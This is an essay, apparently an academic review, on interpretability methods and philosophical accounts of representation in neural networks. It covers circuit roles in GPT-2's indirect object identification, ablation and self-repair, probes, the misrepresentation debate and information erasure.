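*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) describes the three ways one head can build on another. In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the query that the later head matches against other positions, as in the equation above. In key composition, it changes the keys, and so which positions match the query. In value composition, it changes the information that the later head moves. The circuit in GPT-2 small uses all three. The S-inhibition heads act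 on the name movers' queries. The previous token heads act on the induction heads' keys, so the induction heads can attend to "went" as the word after "John". The duplicate token heads and induction heads act mainly on the S-inhibition heads' values, supplying the position that those heads carry to the end of the sentence.

A head can also depend on another head without using its output. Adhikari trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of the task, with six names and no grammar. A model with one layer and one head only learned to give each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about one half. With two heads in the same layer, the model was always right. The heads run in parallel, so neither can use the other's output, but their outputs are added together. Roughly, the first head raises the scores of both names, and the second raises the right name's score further and cancels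 the increase in the wrong name's score.

The first of these heads copies names, so it might well pass Wang and colleagues' test for a name mover. But unlike a name mover, it doesn't select the answer, and without the second head it would leave the two names about equal. (The two roles aren't perfectly separate, as the second head also contributes something to the sum.) Two models can thus do the same task with heads that look alike in isolation but have different roles. Even in GPT-2 small, knowing the heads' roles doesn't settle whether the whole network carries out the obvious algorithm of finding the names, discarding the repeated one and giving the other, especially since researchers have aligned an algorithm for this task to untrained models.

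### A part can matter without having the role it seems to have

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They removed one transistor at a time in an exact simulation and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others were essential for only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that those transistors were specialised for that game.

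When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors in a processor that ran three video games, they found some that only Donkey Kong needed. These transistors aren't specific to Donkey Kong. They carry out simple operations, for instance as parts of a circuit that adds two binary digits, and any program can use them. Donkey Kong happened to need an operation that the other two games didn't. The experiment correctly showed that these transistors are causally relevant to Donkey Kong, but it didn't show their role. A description of that role would have to include the adder, what the adder is connected to, and how the game uses the result. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation instead of running a whole game.

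Hu and colleagues propose distinguishing causal relevance from causal role as one of their principles for inferring mechanisms. Their other principles are to treat the choice of unit (neuron, head or larger population) as a hypothesis, to separate information that is merely present from information that the system uses, to work out how components' roles depend on one another, and to check which parts of an explanation still hold when conditions change. All of these principles rest on the warning that every result depends on how one measures.

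Zebra finches show how a brain area's relevance can differ from its role. If researchers suddenly silence a certain song area in a finch's brain, the bird immediately sings badly. If they destroy the area permanently, the bird also sings badly at first but then recovers. Suddenly silencing the area also disrupts other areas, which causes part of the bad singing. Measuring only the immediate result would therefore exaggerate what the silenced area contributes.

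Ablations in neural networks can mislead in the same direction. Setting a head's output to zero may give later components an input unlike any they normally receive, and the resulting damage is weak evidence of the head's role. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason, so they replaced each output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about repeated names but keeps what such sentences have in common.

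### When other heads make up for the loss

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the right name's lead dropped by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had compensated by changing what they did, an effect known as self-repair.

We can split the effect of an ablation into two terms:

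change in output = loss of the ablated part's contribution + change in all other contributions

If no other part changes in response, the second term is zero and the ablation measures the part's own contribution. With self-repair, the second term offsets the first. For the name movers, the offset was almost complete, so an ordinary ablation score would make them look unimportant, even though path patching had shown that they are among the heads with the largest direct effect on the output.

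Wang and colleagues selected eight of the heads that compensated for the ablation as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of them behaved like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the first "John", and one attended to the second "John". Part of the compensation came from the negative name movers, whose effect became less negative and, in one case, positive. All these heads had the same weights as before, but their input had changed because the stream no longer contained the name movers' output.

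An ablation produces a slightly different mechanism, in which the remaining parts may have new roles. It would be wrong to conclude that the backup heads were already moving names before the ablation, or that the name movers weren't because performance dropped only a little. The name movers had that function even though other heads could take over, just as the left kidney in Cummins's example has its function even if the right one would take over the work.

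It is unclear why a network would have backups. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause may be dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so favors networks that can work without any one part. Later work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that backups compensate only partially and by an amount that varies from one input to another, so researchers can't correct for them just by adding a fixed percentage to every ablation score.

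One remedy is to hold the other heads at their original values while changing one, as path patching does. This stops them from compensating and isolates the changed head's direct contribution. Another is to ablate several parts separately and then together. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice that had to remember a movement before making it. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, its activity didn't recover before it was time to move. It took both results to show that each hemisphere can keep the plan going and restore it in the other.

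Wang and colleagues used a similar idea to check whether they had missed anything. With only the circuit intact and everything outside it averaged out, the model kept 87% of its lead. But a circuit can do this and still omit a backup, so they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the damage. If the circuit includes every head that matters, the damage should be equal. The circuit passed this test for random selections of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst case found selections where the difference was as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit was evidently incomplete, and the roles of its 26 heads depend on an organisation that nobody has fully described. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs out of their analysis, although the model can't do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer removed.

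### The same heads in other settings

If roles depend on context, the same head should sometimes have different roles on different tasks. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for this in three small Pythia language models. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the sum is greater than 7, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. The rules came from two families, which gave six combinations of model and task. For each combination, Wang selected heads that responded to the labels in the examples and tested whether each one pushed the model towards the right answer (a "writer") or away from it (a "canceller").

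Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, on 500 new prompts per combination. Removing the writers lowered accuracy. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the writers reduced the log-odds of the right label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers increased them by 0.29. Removing both groups together changed almost nothing, so testing only the combined removal would have made these heads look irrelevant.

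Wang then tested the same groups of heads, in the smallest model, on prompts asking for antonyms. Removing one group of cancellers lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so these heads supported the right answer here after opposing it on the number task. The cancellers from the other family of rules had no clear effect on antonyms, and both groups still opposed the right answer on prompts asking for a country's capital. A single head in layer 11 showed a much smaller reversal. Removing it lowered the logit by 0.069 on antonyms and had an effect near zero on capitals.

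This is fairly direct evidence that the same weights can help on one task and hinder on another, but it has two weaknesses. The models were only 54.6% to 60.8% accurate on the number tasks, where guessing would give about 50%, so the cancellers may be interfering with a computation that hardly works. Wang also measured the number tasks by the difference between two labels but the word tasks by the score of the right answer alone, so the change of role coincides with a change of metric.

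Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, studied how one head's behaviour depends on another's. They gave models sequences in which the same tokens recur in different orders. For example, c comes before a in the chunk "b c a" but before b in "c b a". A simple induction head that attends to whatever has followed c would often be wrong. The head has to attend to tokens that followed c in the same kind of chunk. In all of the models they tested, Saanum and colleagues found heads that learn to do this within a sequence.

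In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of these induction heads was head 3 in layer 14. Head 4 in layer 13 always attends to the immediately preceding token, so it looks like an ordinary previous token head, which should only help the induction head find tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. When Saanum and colleagues set head 4's output to zero on 84 random sequences, the induction head still attended mostly to such tokens, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right context, which chance alone would achieve 33% of the time.

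They conclude that the earlier head, despite its simple attention pattern, passes on information about the wider context. A probe on its output supports this, since it detected with over 90% accuracy whether the current chunk was of the same kind as the last. The ablation doesn't quite show that supplying context is all the earlier head does. It may also help to find successors, and other previous token heads may have made up for its absence in finding successors but not in supplying context. Either way, "attends to the previous token" correctly describes the head in isolation but leaves out the most interesting part of its role. The later head, in turn, is sensitive to context only while an earlier head supplies that context.

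The opposite mistake is to give a component too narrow a role after studying it on only one task. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", language models give "Tokyo" a higher score than they would without the first sentence. Earlier researchers found heads that cause this kind of distraction and argued that they were largely specific to a task or relation. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search in Llama-3.1-8B for 19 relations, such as a country and its capital or an object and its colour. They looked for the 80 heads whose removal did most to restore the model's preference for the right answer, both for each relation separately and for all the relations mixed together.

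Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 appeared in at least one of the 19 specific searches, but 19 random sets of 80 from the model's 1,024 heads would include about 63 of them by chance. The average overlap between the mixed set and a specific one is a better measure. It was about 33 heads, whereas two random sets would share about 6. Removing heads that appeared in many of the specific searches had strong effects, while removing those that appeared rarely had almost none.

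Removing the mixed set of heads scored 1.46 on average, on a scale where 1 means undoing all the harm from the distracting sentence. Removing sets found on the relation being tested scored slightly less, at 1.40. Even so, a set found on one relation worked much better on that relation than on others, so the heads are not all interchangeable. Zheng and Shi propose a shared core with smaller additions for each relation. The scores above 1 call for caution because they mean the ablations do more than repair the damage. Zheng and Shi also acknowledge that their method finds heads that matter without showing what those heads compute. The heads in the shared core may have one common role, or they may be like transistors, which many different programs use.

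### What a label can claim

One objection is that a head's role only appears to change because our descriptions of it are incomplete. Its weights don't change after training, so it computes the same function of its input on every prompt, and it seems that one description of that function would be enough.

A trained network's weights stay fixed, which makes networks much easier to study than brains. This is also why Wang and colleagues could calculate from the weights that the name movers copy names. A head's weights define a function from the whole residual stream, at every position the head can draw on, to an output. But labels like "name mover" or "previous token head" describe only how this function behaves on a small range of inputs. Removing the name movers gave the backup heads inputs outside their usual range, and they behaved differently even though their weights hadn't changed.

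A simple description of an attention head can leave out more as the model trains. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged each head's attention between every pair of token types over a large body of text, and used the averages to predict the head's output. Early in the training of three Pythia models, they could replace all attention heads with these averages and the models predicted text almost as well. This stopped working at about the time induction appeared, and the gap between the original models and the altered ones grew from then on. Fixed associations between tokens can therefore describe what a head does very early in training, but in a mature model the departures from the average are an important part of what heads do.

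A complete description of a head's function would state what the head adds to the stream for every possible input. It wouldn't be enough to determine the head's role, because how that addition affects the answer also depends on the weights in later heads and in the final step that turns the stream into scores. Those weights are fixed too, so a complete description of the whole network would determine every component's role.

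"Name mover" is still a good label for a fairly stable ability, but it is misleading if it also suggests that the head finds the right name. Wang and colleagues tested their understanding by adding a sentence that also repeated Mary's name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". The researchers did not fully trace what happens in these cases, but the failure is what we would expect if the name movers depend on other heads for information about which name has occurred twice.

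"S-inhibition head" is a different sort of label because it describes an effect on other heads. It would make no sense outside the circuit, just as it would make no sense to call a heart a distributor of oxygen in a body without blood. A careful claim about such a head has to include the behaviour, the range of inputs, and the components that use the output. For instance, on sentences like those in the templates, the four heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers use this to attend elsewhere.

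That is close to a claim about representation, because it involves information and something that uses it. But Craver's sense of a role is too broad to give the kind of function that representation requires. Cancellers have a role in producing wrong answers in the same sense that cholesterol has a role in heart attacks, and cholesterol does not malfunction when a patient stays healthy.

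## What a component must do to count as a representation

Heart valves and cholesterol have roles in Craver's sense, so a component needs more than a role to be a representation. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) recalls asking researchers how the nodes in the new neural network models functioned as representations when he was a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s. They often answered with a shrug and "what else could they be doing?" He came to think that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain how it serves as one in the system, a demand he named the job description challenge.

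A theory of content doesn't explain what makes a state a representation. It may specify that a state is about flies rather than bees, but only on the assumption that the state is about something. Ward (2026) also separates the question of what a state represents from the question of whether it represents anything, on the grounds that a state is a representation only if it plays a particular functional role.

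Ramsey mainly criticizes what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever it reliably responds to. He thinks such states are often just relays. For example, the firing pin of a gun responds to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but we can explain this without supposing the pin represents the trigger. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* says that Ramsey thinks scientists rely on the receptor notion when they attribute representations to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs, and the prey-detecting mechanism in Venus flytraps.

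### A neuron that fires for curves

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 closely resemble those edge-detecting cells, and we can describe them without using the word "represent". Earlier filters excite a curve detector when they are active in a certain arrangement, which usually happens when the image contains a curve at a certain angle. The detector then excites or inhibits neurons in later layers. What do we add by saying that the detector represents a curve?

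When we say that a neuron represents curves, perhaps we are summarising what makes it fire. Countless combinations of pixels excite it, and "curve" describes what they have in common, so we can predict how the neuron will respond to a curve in an untested colour. But we could make the same prediction by saying only that the neuron responds to curves, without mentioning representation.

A better answer is that a component must be able to be wrong to count as a representation. Suppose a neuron that fires at curves also fires strongly at a row of short straight lines, and the network misclassifies the image. If the neuron represents curves, this firing is an error that may explain the misclassification, rather than just a response to one more kind of input. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) makes the same point about a neural state in a frog that is usually caused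 by flies but occasionally by bees. On a purely causal theory, the state represents "fly or bee" and is never incorrect.

Ramsey accepts some internal representations. Near the end of his book, he compares two imaginary driverless cars that steer round a winding track. In one, a rod turns the steering wheel the opposite way when something pushes the rod inwards. In the other, a rudder moves along a groove, and the front wheels point the same way as the rudder. The rod is only a receptor, but the groove has to match the shape of the track, so it works like a map. Ramsey counts the parts of a map or model as stand-ins for the things they model.

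By this standard, a single curve detector probably fails, but a group of states that together model something could pass. Millière and Buckner describe a candidate, a transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its activations mirror the board, and when researchers flipped the state for one square, the transformer predicted moves legal on the altered board. However, the transformer seems to rely on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent model of the game.

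Others argue that receptors can represent. Akagi replies that scientists attribute representations only to systems they think of as organisms, which rules out a gun's firing pin. This may be true, but it doesn't help much with neural networks, because deciding whether to think of a language model as an organism is no easier than deciding whether its parts represent. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* argues that even a state whose job is to link one specific input to one specific response can represent. The test is to change the information the state conveys without changing its causal role. Suppose a prey-detecting cell kept all its effects but started firing at random. The animal would respond to the cell as before and go hungry. But a gun with a pin that moved at random would also work badly, so this test may count the firing pin as a representation too.

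Ward is stricter about states that direct behaviour, and counts them as representations only if they are not tied to particular behaviours. If the activation of the string circuit's type classifier means "close with a double mark", the classifier is a directive state. It would then fail Ward's condition, because it has only one use within the 12-node circuit.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from conditions that many philosophers already accept and works out how to test for them in language models. Suppose a network performs a task D. Let h(s) be the activations of some part of the network on an input s, and h(D) the whole set of these activations across the task. Harding suggests that h(D) represents a property Z if

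1. h(D) carries information about Z (information);
2. the network uses this information to perform D (use); and
3. it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z on some input s (misrepresentation).

The first two conditions concern h(D) because an activation carries no information in isolation. We can't tell anything about the opening quotation mark from a neuron's activation of 0.7 unless we also know what values the neuron takes on other strings.

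Researchers can test for information with a probe. If L is the probe's expected loss on new inputs, measured in bits, then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

where I is the information that the activations carry about Z, H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If single and double marks are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the type of mark. To test for use, researchers remove the information, leave everything else as it was, and check whether performance gets worse in the way they would expect.

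Harding includes the third condition because we want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT, an older language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Similarly, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a small network that compares faces. When the network gives the wrong label, it seems natural to say that one part misrepresents two faces as having the same expression.

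To test such an explanation, Harding would take the mistake and correct the state. The researcher changes the activations so that probes come closer to saying "noun", while probes for other properties give about the same answers as before. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word. Formally, the change a has to satisfy

KL(p ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < KL(p ‖ g(h(s)))

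where p is the true answer, g is a probe, and KL measures how far the probe's prediction is from the truth. This has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the way the rest of the network extracts the property. Nobody can check them all, so the evidence comes in degrees. Harding also calls the three conditions building blocks for a theory of representation, and not necessary and sufficient conditions.

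### Yetman's case against requiring misrepresentation

Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, keeps conditions much like the first two and drops the third. On this account, a state R of a system S represents a feature z (here a content) if

1. R carries information about z;
2. S can exploit this information;
3. exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z; and
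4. R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. The four conditions are jointly sufficient, and Yetman leaves open whether they are necessary. His main example is a driver's map of Toronto. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk couldn't exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because none of the driver's behaviour relates to ink.

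Harding's argument for the third condition links correct representation to success and misrepresentation to failure. Yetman denies that either link is reliable. A driver who holds a perfect map upside down keeps getting lost. A map that shows only the highways correctly still works for a driver who stays on them. Whether a representation helps depends on how the system uses it, so Yetman sees no need to include misrepresentation among the criteria for identifying representations. He also objects that Harding ties representations to a single task. A map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

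These examples show that error and failure don't always occur together, but they don't show that something incapable of error could be a representation. The second map is wrong about most of Toronto, even though its driver arrives safely. Yetman also argues that knowledge is a representational state that can't misrepresent, since nobody can know something false. This argument seems weaker, because if the facts had been different, the same brain state might have been a false belief rather than knowledge.

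*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also calls Harding's third condition, misrepresentation, redundant for its purposes. The paper still requires the states to be accurate, and presumably any state that we can assess for accuracy can also be inaccurate. Leaving misrepresentation off a list of conditions therefore doesn't imply that representations are never wrong.

Neither list by itself meets Ramsey's challenge. A gun's firing pin seems to satisfy all four of Yetman's conditions: its position carries information about the trigger, the gun uses that information, the gun fires reliably in varied conditions, and the pin is part of the mechanism. The pin also passes a version of the correction test in Harding's third condition, which might appear to exclude it. Suppose a gun goes off because somebody dropped it. The pin was forward although nobody had pulled the trigger, and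 holding it back would have improved the outcome.

Both philosophers could reply that we should talk of representations only where this explains more than the causal story does. Harding has in mind complex linguistic tasks, which she thinks have no other clear explanation. Yetman borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder in many different conditions. If the squirrel represents its goal and its surroundings, one explanation covers every case, whereas a purely physical explanation would differ each time. This is a good argument for attributing representations to squirrels and perhaps to large language models, but it is much weaker for the string circuit, whose causal explanation fits in a paragraph.

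### Is a forced error an error?

When an interchange intervention on the type classifier makes the model close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark, has the neuron misrepresented the opening mark, or have the researchers only broken the circuit?

Cases from neuroscience suggest that a forced state can misrepresent. Baker and colleagues mention experiments in which electrically stimulating the fusiform face area, a brain area involved in recognising faces, made people see something like a face. It seems natural to say that these people's brains misrepresented what was in front of them, even though an electrode caused the activity. The rest of the brain dealt with that activity as it normally would. The same is true of the string circuit if researchers set the neuron to a value it often takes on real text. If they instead set it to some enormous number, later components might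 produce nonsense, and it would be better to call the circuit broken than to say it misrepresents.

But forcing a value has predictable effects on relays too. For example, pushing a firing pin forward by hand fires the gun. Moving the needle of a fuel gauge makes the reading false because the gauge already had the job of showing the fuel level. Opening a door creates no such error, since the door wasn't there to show anything. So if the classifier already represents the type of mark, the forced value misrepresents it. If we don't yet know whether the neuron is a representation, we can't find out by forcing its value.

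Mistakes that a network makes without interference are better evidence. Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists makes such mistakes because it measures depth with an average, which gets diluted in long lists. One could raise the diluted value to what it would be in a short list of the same depth and see whether the model then closes the list correctly. If it does, the head may have misrepresented the list's depth, but its original value was still an accurate measure of how densely the brackets were packed. We can call that value wrong only if the head's function is to measure depth.

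Millière and Buckner think this problem is general. Testing what information a state carries and how the model uses it can't distinguish a state that misrepresents from one that merely passes on a cause. A theory of content therefore has to supply a standard of correctness, usually based on what training selected the state for. Given such a standard, they recommend a test much like Harding's. If a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, we can check whether a probe decodes "plural" from the relevant state, and whether shifting the state towards "singular" corrects the verb. They regard a positive result as good but not conclusive evidence that misrepresentation caused the mistake.

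### Errors by the model's own standard

A language model may have no standard of its own by which a false statement counts as an error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve, raises this worry. If a model writes that the earth is flat, we can say that it is wrong, but Steve compares this to a false statement in Wikipedia, which is wrong only because of how we interpret it. By its own standard, the model is doing a good job of predicting the next tokens, since "the earth is flat" may be the best continuation of a post by someone who believes it.

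If a model's training rewarded prediction, Millière and Buckner would call it a fallacy to infer from this that the model only predicts tokens. A training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Developers also train chatbots for other purposes, such as giving helpful and honest answers, though this doesn't apply to models trained only to predict text.

Even purely predictive models make mistakes. A reader of the dialogue suggested that if a neuron for horses fires at a cow at night, this is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, such as about what a flashlight will reveal. If the observer considers a horse and a cow equally likely, perhaps the neuron means "horse or cow at night". Similarly, a model that takes a singular subject for a plural one will give too low a probability to the verb that follows, which is a mistake by the standard of prediction. Steve's objection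 is therefore strong against the claim that a purely predictive model misrepresents the shape of the earth, but not against the claim that it misrepresents the grammar of a sentence.

### One finding at three levels

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of representation rather than trying to settle on one set of conditions. Level 1 requires only that a component carry information, Level 2 that the information be useful or usable, and Level 3 that it actually be used. The same component can count as a representation at one level and not at another.

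For example, the signals that leave the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, so they represent the object at Level 1. Extracting this information takes a lot of further processing. If "usable" means that a linear decoder could extract the information, the retina doesn't represent the object's identity at Level 2, but later visual areas do. Level 1 doesn't capture this progress, because processing can make more of the information about the input usable but can't add any.

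To see how Levels 2 and 3 differ, suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and has to judge their overall direction. Many cells may carry information about the directions of particular dots or clusters. These cells all represent directions at Level 2 because the information is potentially useful, but only the ones that affect the judgement represent directions at Level 3. In monkeys, intervening on one visual area changes their decisions, which is evidence that cells there represent direction at Level 3.

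The imaginary quote detector is slightly more active on double marks, so a simple probe could read the type of mark off it. It therefore represents the type at Levels 1 and 2, but not at Level 3, because the attention head gets the type from the classifier. Two researchers using different levels could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether the detector "represents the type of mark."

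The levels aren't just increasingly strict versions of one definition. Some cells in a mouse's brain seem to represent maze routes that the mouse has only imagined. This could be useful for planning, so it fits Level 2, but it is hard to say what the cells carry information about in the sense of Level 1. Researchers have also identified neurons that support prey-catching in frogs, as Level 3 requires, but still disagree about exactly what those neurons represent.

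Misrepresentation is possible at Levels 2 and 3, for different reasons. People sometimes see faces in electrical sockets. If the face area responds to sockets just as it does to faces, then at Level 1 it represents "face or socket" and is never wrong. At Level 2 we can call the response to sockets wrong if the relevant task is identifying other people. But the researcher decides what the relevant task is, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about this. At Level 3 a misrepresentation is a state that actually leads to a mistake, as when someone reaches for an object that isn't there.

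Interpretability researchers who want to explain behaviour usually need Level 3. But even there, causal influence alone doesn't meet Ramsey's standard, since a firing pin helps make a gun fire without representing anything. Some who work at Level 3 also require that past selection favoured the state for its role, which would give the state the representational job that causal influence alone doesn't.

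### Tacit knowledge

A network's causal structure might instead support the claim that it knows something, even if none of its components is a representation. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which is meant to be more than behaving in line with a rule but less than explicitly representing it.

A network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin" might have memorised every sentence separately. Or it might process every sentence about the Eiffel Tower through one internal mechanism and every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate through another. Both networks could give the same outputs, but only the second has a causal structure that matches the pattern in what the sentences mean. Davies calls this match causal systematicity. We can test for it by intervening, because changing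 a shared mechanism should change how the network completes all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower.

Davies also requires that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs with similar meanings share a property that leads them to the same mechanism. He thought that neural networks with distributed representations couldn't meet this last requirement, because the activations for "coffee" differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that it is enough for the activations to be close together, as they are in language models.

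Budding's evidence for shared mechanisms comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's MLP weights to change single facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts alone. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the effects were not perfectly specific and partly because another team found that edits in other places worked about as well. The mechanism may therefore be spread over several layers.

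On this account, the shared mechanism need not have a meaning. Tacit knowledge is therefore easier to establish from a circuit than representation is, because the main condition for tacit knowledge is causal, but finding it also shows less. Ramsey argues that talk of tacit representation confuses representing something with being disposed to behave in certain ways. Causal systematicity is more than a disposition to behave, because a network that had memorised its answers could behave the same way without being causally systematic. Still, Ramsey could accept everything Budding says about the mechanism and deny that it represents the Eiffel Tower.

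### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan takes a deflationary view of content. On her account, a computational theory explains a capacity by specifying the mathematical function a mechanism computes. Saying that the mechanism's states represent edges or flies adds a gloss to this explanation, which shows how the computation contributes to the capacity we want to explain. Which gloss we choose depends partly on our purposes.

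On this view, a curve detector computes a certain function of pixel values, and the label "curve" explains why that function is useful for recognising things in photographs. If engineers fed the network pictures of sound waves instead, the neuron would do the same arithmetic, but we might describe it differently. This is a reasonable answer to Ramsey's question. Calling the neuron a representation relates the causes we know about to the task, without revealing another cause inside the network. Egan's view also makes sense of the dispute over whether a frog's neurons represent flies, food or small dark moving things, since biologists may need different descriptions for different purposes.

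A drawback of the view, though, is that it makes error depend partly on us. If "noun" is only a gloss on BERT's internal state, then whether BERT misrepresented "waltzes" depends on how we choose to describe that state. A realist about content could object that Harding's correction would work or fail regardless of anyone's interest in parts of speech. Egan can agree, because the correction changes activations, and its success would show only that BERT accepts the sentence when given the value that nouns normally produce. The realist still needs a standard of correctness that doesn't come from us to show that this value means "noun", and that BERT was therefore wrong to have a different one.

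## Testing whether a network uses the information a component carries

Whichever account of content is right, saying that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" explains its mistake only if the rest of the network uses the state in question. Probes show only that the information can be recovered from that state. Erasure and interchange interventions can show whether the network uses the information, though they can also mislead.

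### What a probe can show

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. This might be possible with the right apparatus, but it wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Activations are a bit like the ripples, since they depend on the input and usually carry information about many of its properties.

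A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned in training rather than what the network represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this in 2019 using control tasks. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe to predict made-up labels, which they assigned to each word at random and kept the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned anything about these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. A linear probe and a small neural network probe both got about 97% of the parts of speech right. On the random labels, the linear probe got about 71% and the neural network probe about 93%. The neural network probe's success with parts of speech was therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling.

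Control tasks don't show whether the network needs the information. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense couldn't help. Probes still recovered the property. Much of the information came from the word embeddings the models started with, but in synthetic tasks probes also recovered a property well above chance when it varied at random. Similarly, Hu and colleagues write that researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the human visual system, but that only some of these signals predict how the person will categorise it.

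These studies used models that are now old and small, but the problem hasn't gone away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score R with two others. The floor F is the score that a predictor can get from some simple description of the input, and the ceiling C is the best possible score given the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers this share of it:

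U = (R − F) / (C − F)

Garg applied this to a well-known finding that probes can predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations. For places around the world, a baseline that used only short sequences of letters in the names reached an R² of 0.61 (where 1 is perfect). The published probes still closed 63% to 77% of the gap between that score and 1. For places in New York City, however, the baseline scored 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so their scores are no evidence of a map of the city. The text often contains the name of a borough, which reveals much of the location.

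A falling probe score can also mislead, because it may reflect less informative data rather than a worse representation. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires working out how much the studies really differ. On a new kind of data, the R² of a probe for one important quantity dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered 82% of the headroom, compared with 78% before. The network was therefore extracting about as large a share of what the data offered as it had before.

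Garg's method measures what information activations carry beyond a simple description that serves as the baseline. This is a clear improvement on raw accuracy, although the result depends on which description the researcher chooses. Garg says that the method doesn't test whether the network uses the information.

### Removing the information

The natural next step is to delete the information and see whether the network gets worse. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this to BERT in a 2021 paper called *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, which gave them a direction w in activation space, and removed the part of each activation h that lay along it:

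h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

They then trained a new classifier on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear classifier could find the property. Finally, they let BERT predict words from the altered activations. Removing anything from a network tends to do some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations lowered its accuracy at predicting words from about 94% to 62%, while removing random directions left it at about 90%. A probe could detect where phrases began with about 85% accuracy, but removing this information made no difference to BERT's predictions. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much BERT depended on the property.

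Erasure can remove too much. If plural subjects in the data are also mostly animals, a classifier trained to detect plurals may pick up on animals, and deleting its direction removes some information about both. Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma showed in 2022 that a classifier is likely to rely on correlated properties even in very favourable conditions. In the worst case, removing everything it relies on destroys all the information the task needs.

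Erasing a property can also remove too little. A network may use information in a form that linear classifiers can't detect, or a later layer may recompute the property from the surrounding words. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this with LEACE, a method that provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property while changing the activations as little as possible. They applied it at every layer so that later layers had less chance to restore the property. Nonlinear traces can still survive. The network may therefore still be using a property even if erasing it has no effect, and a collapse in performance may be due to other information that was removed along with the property.

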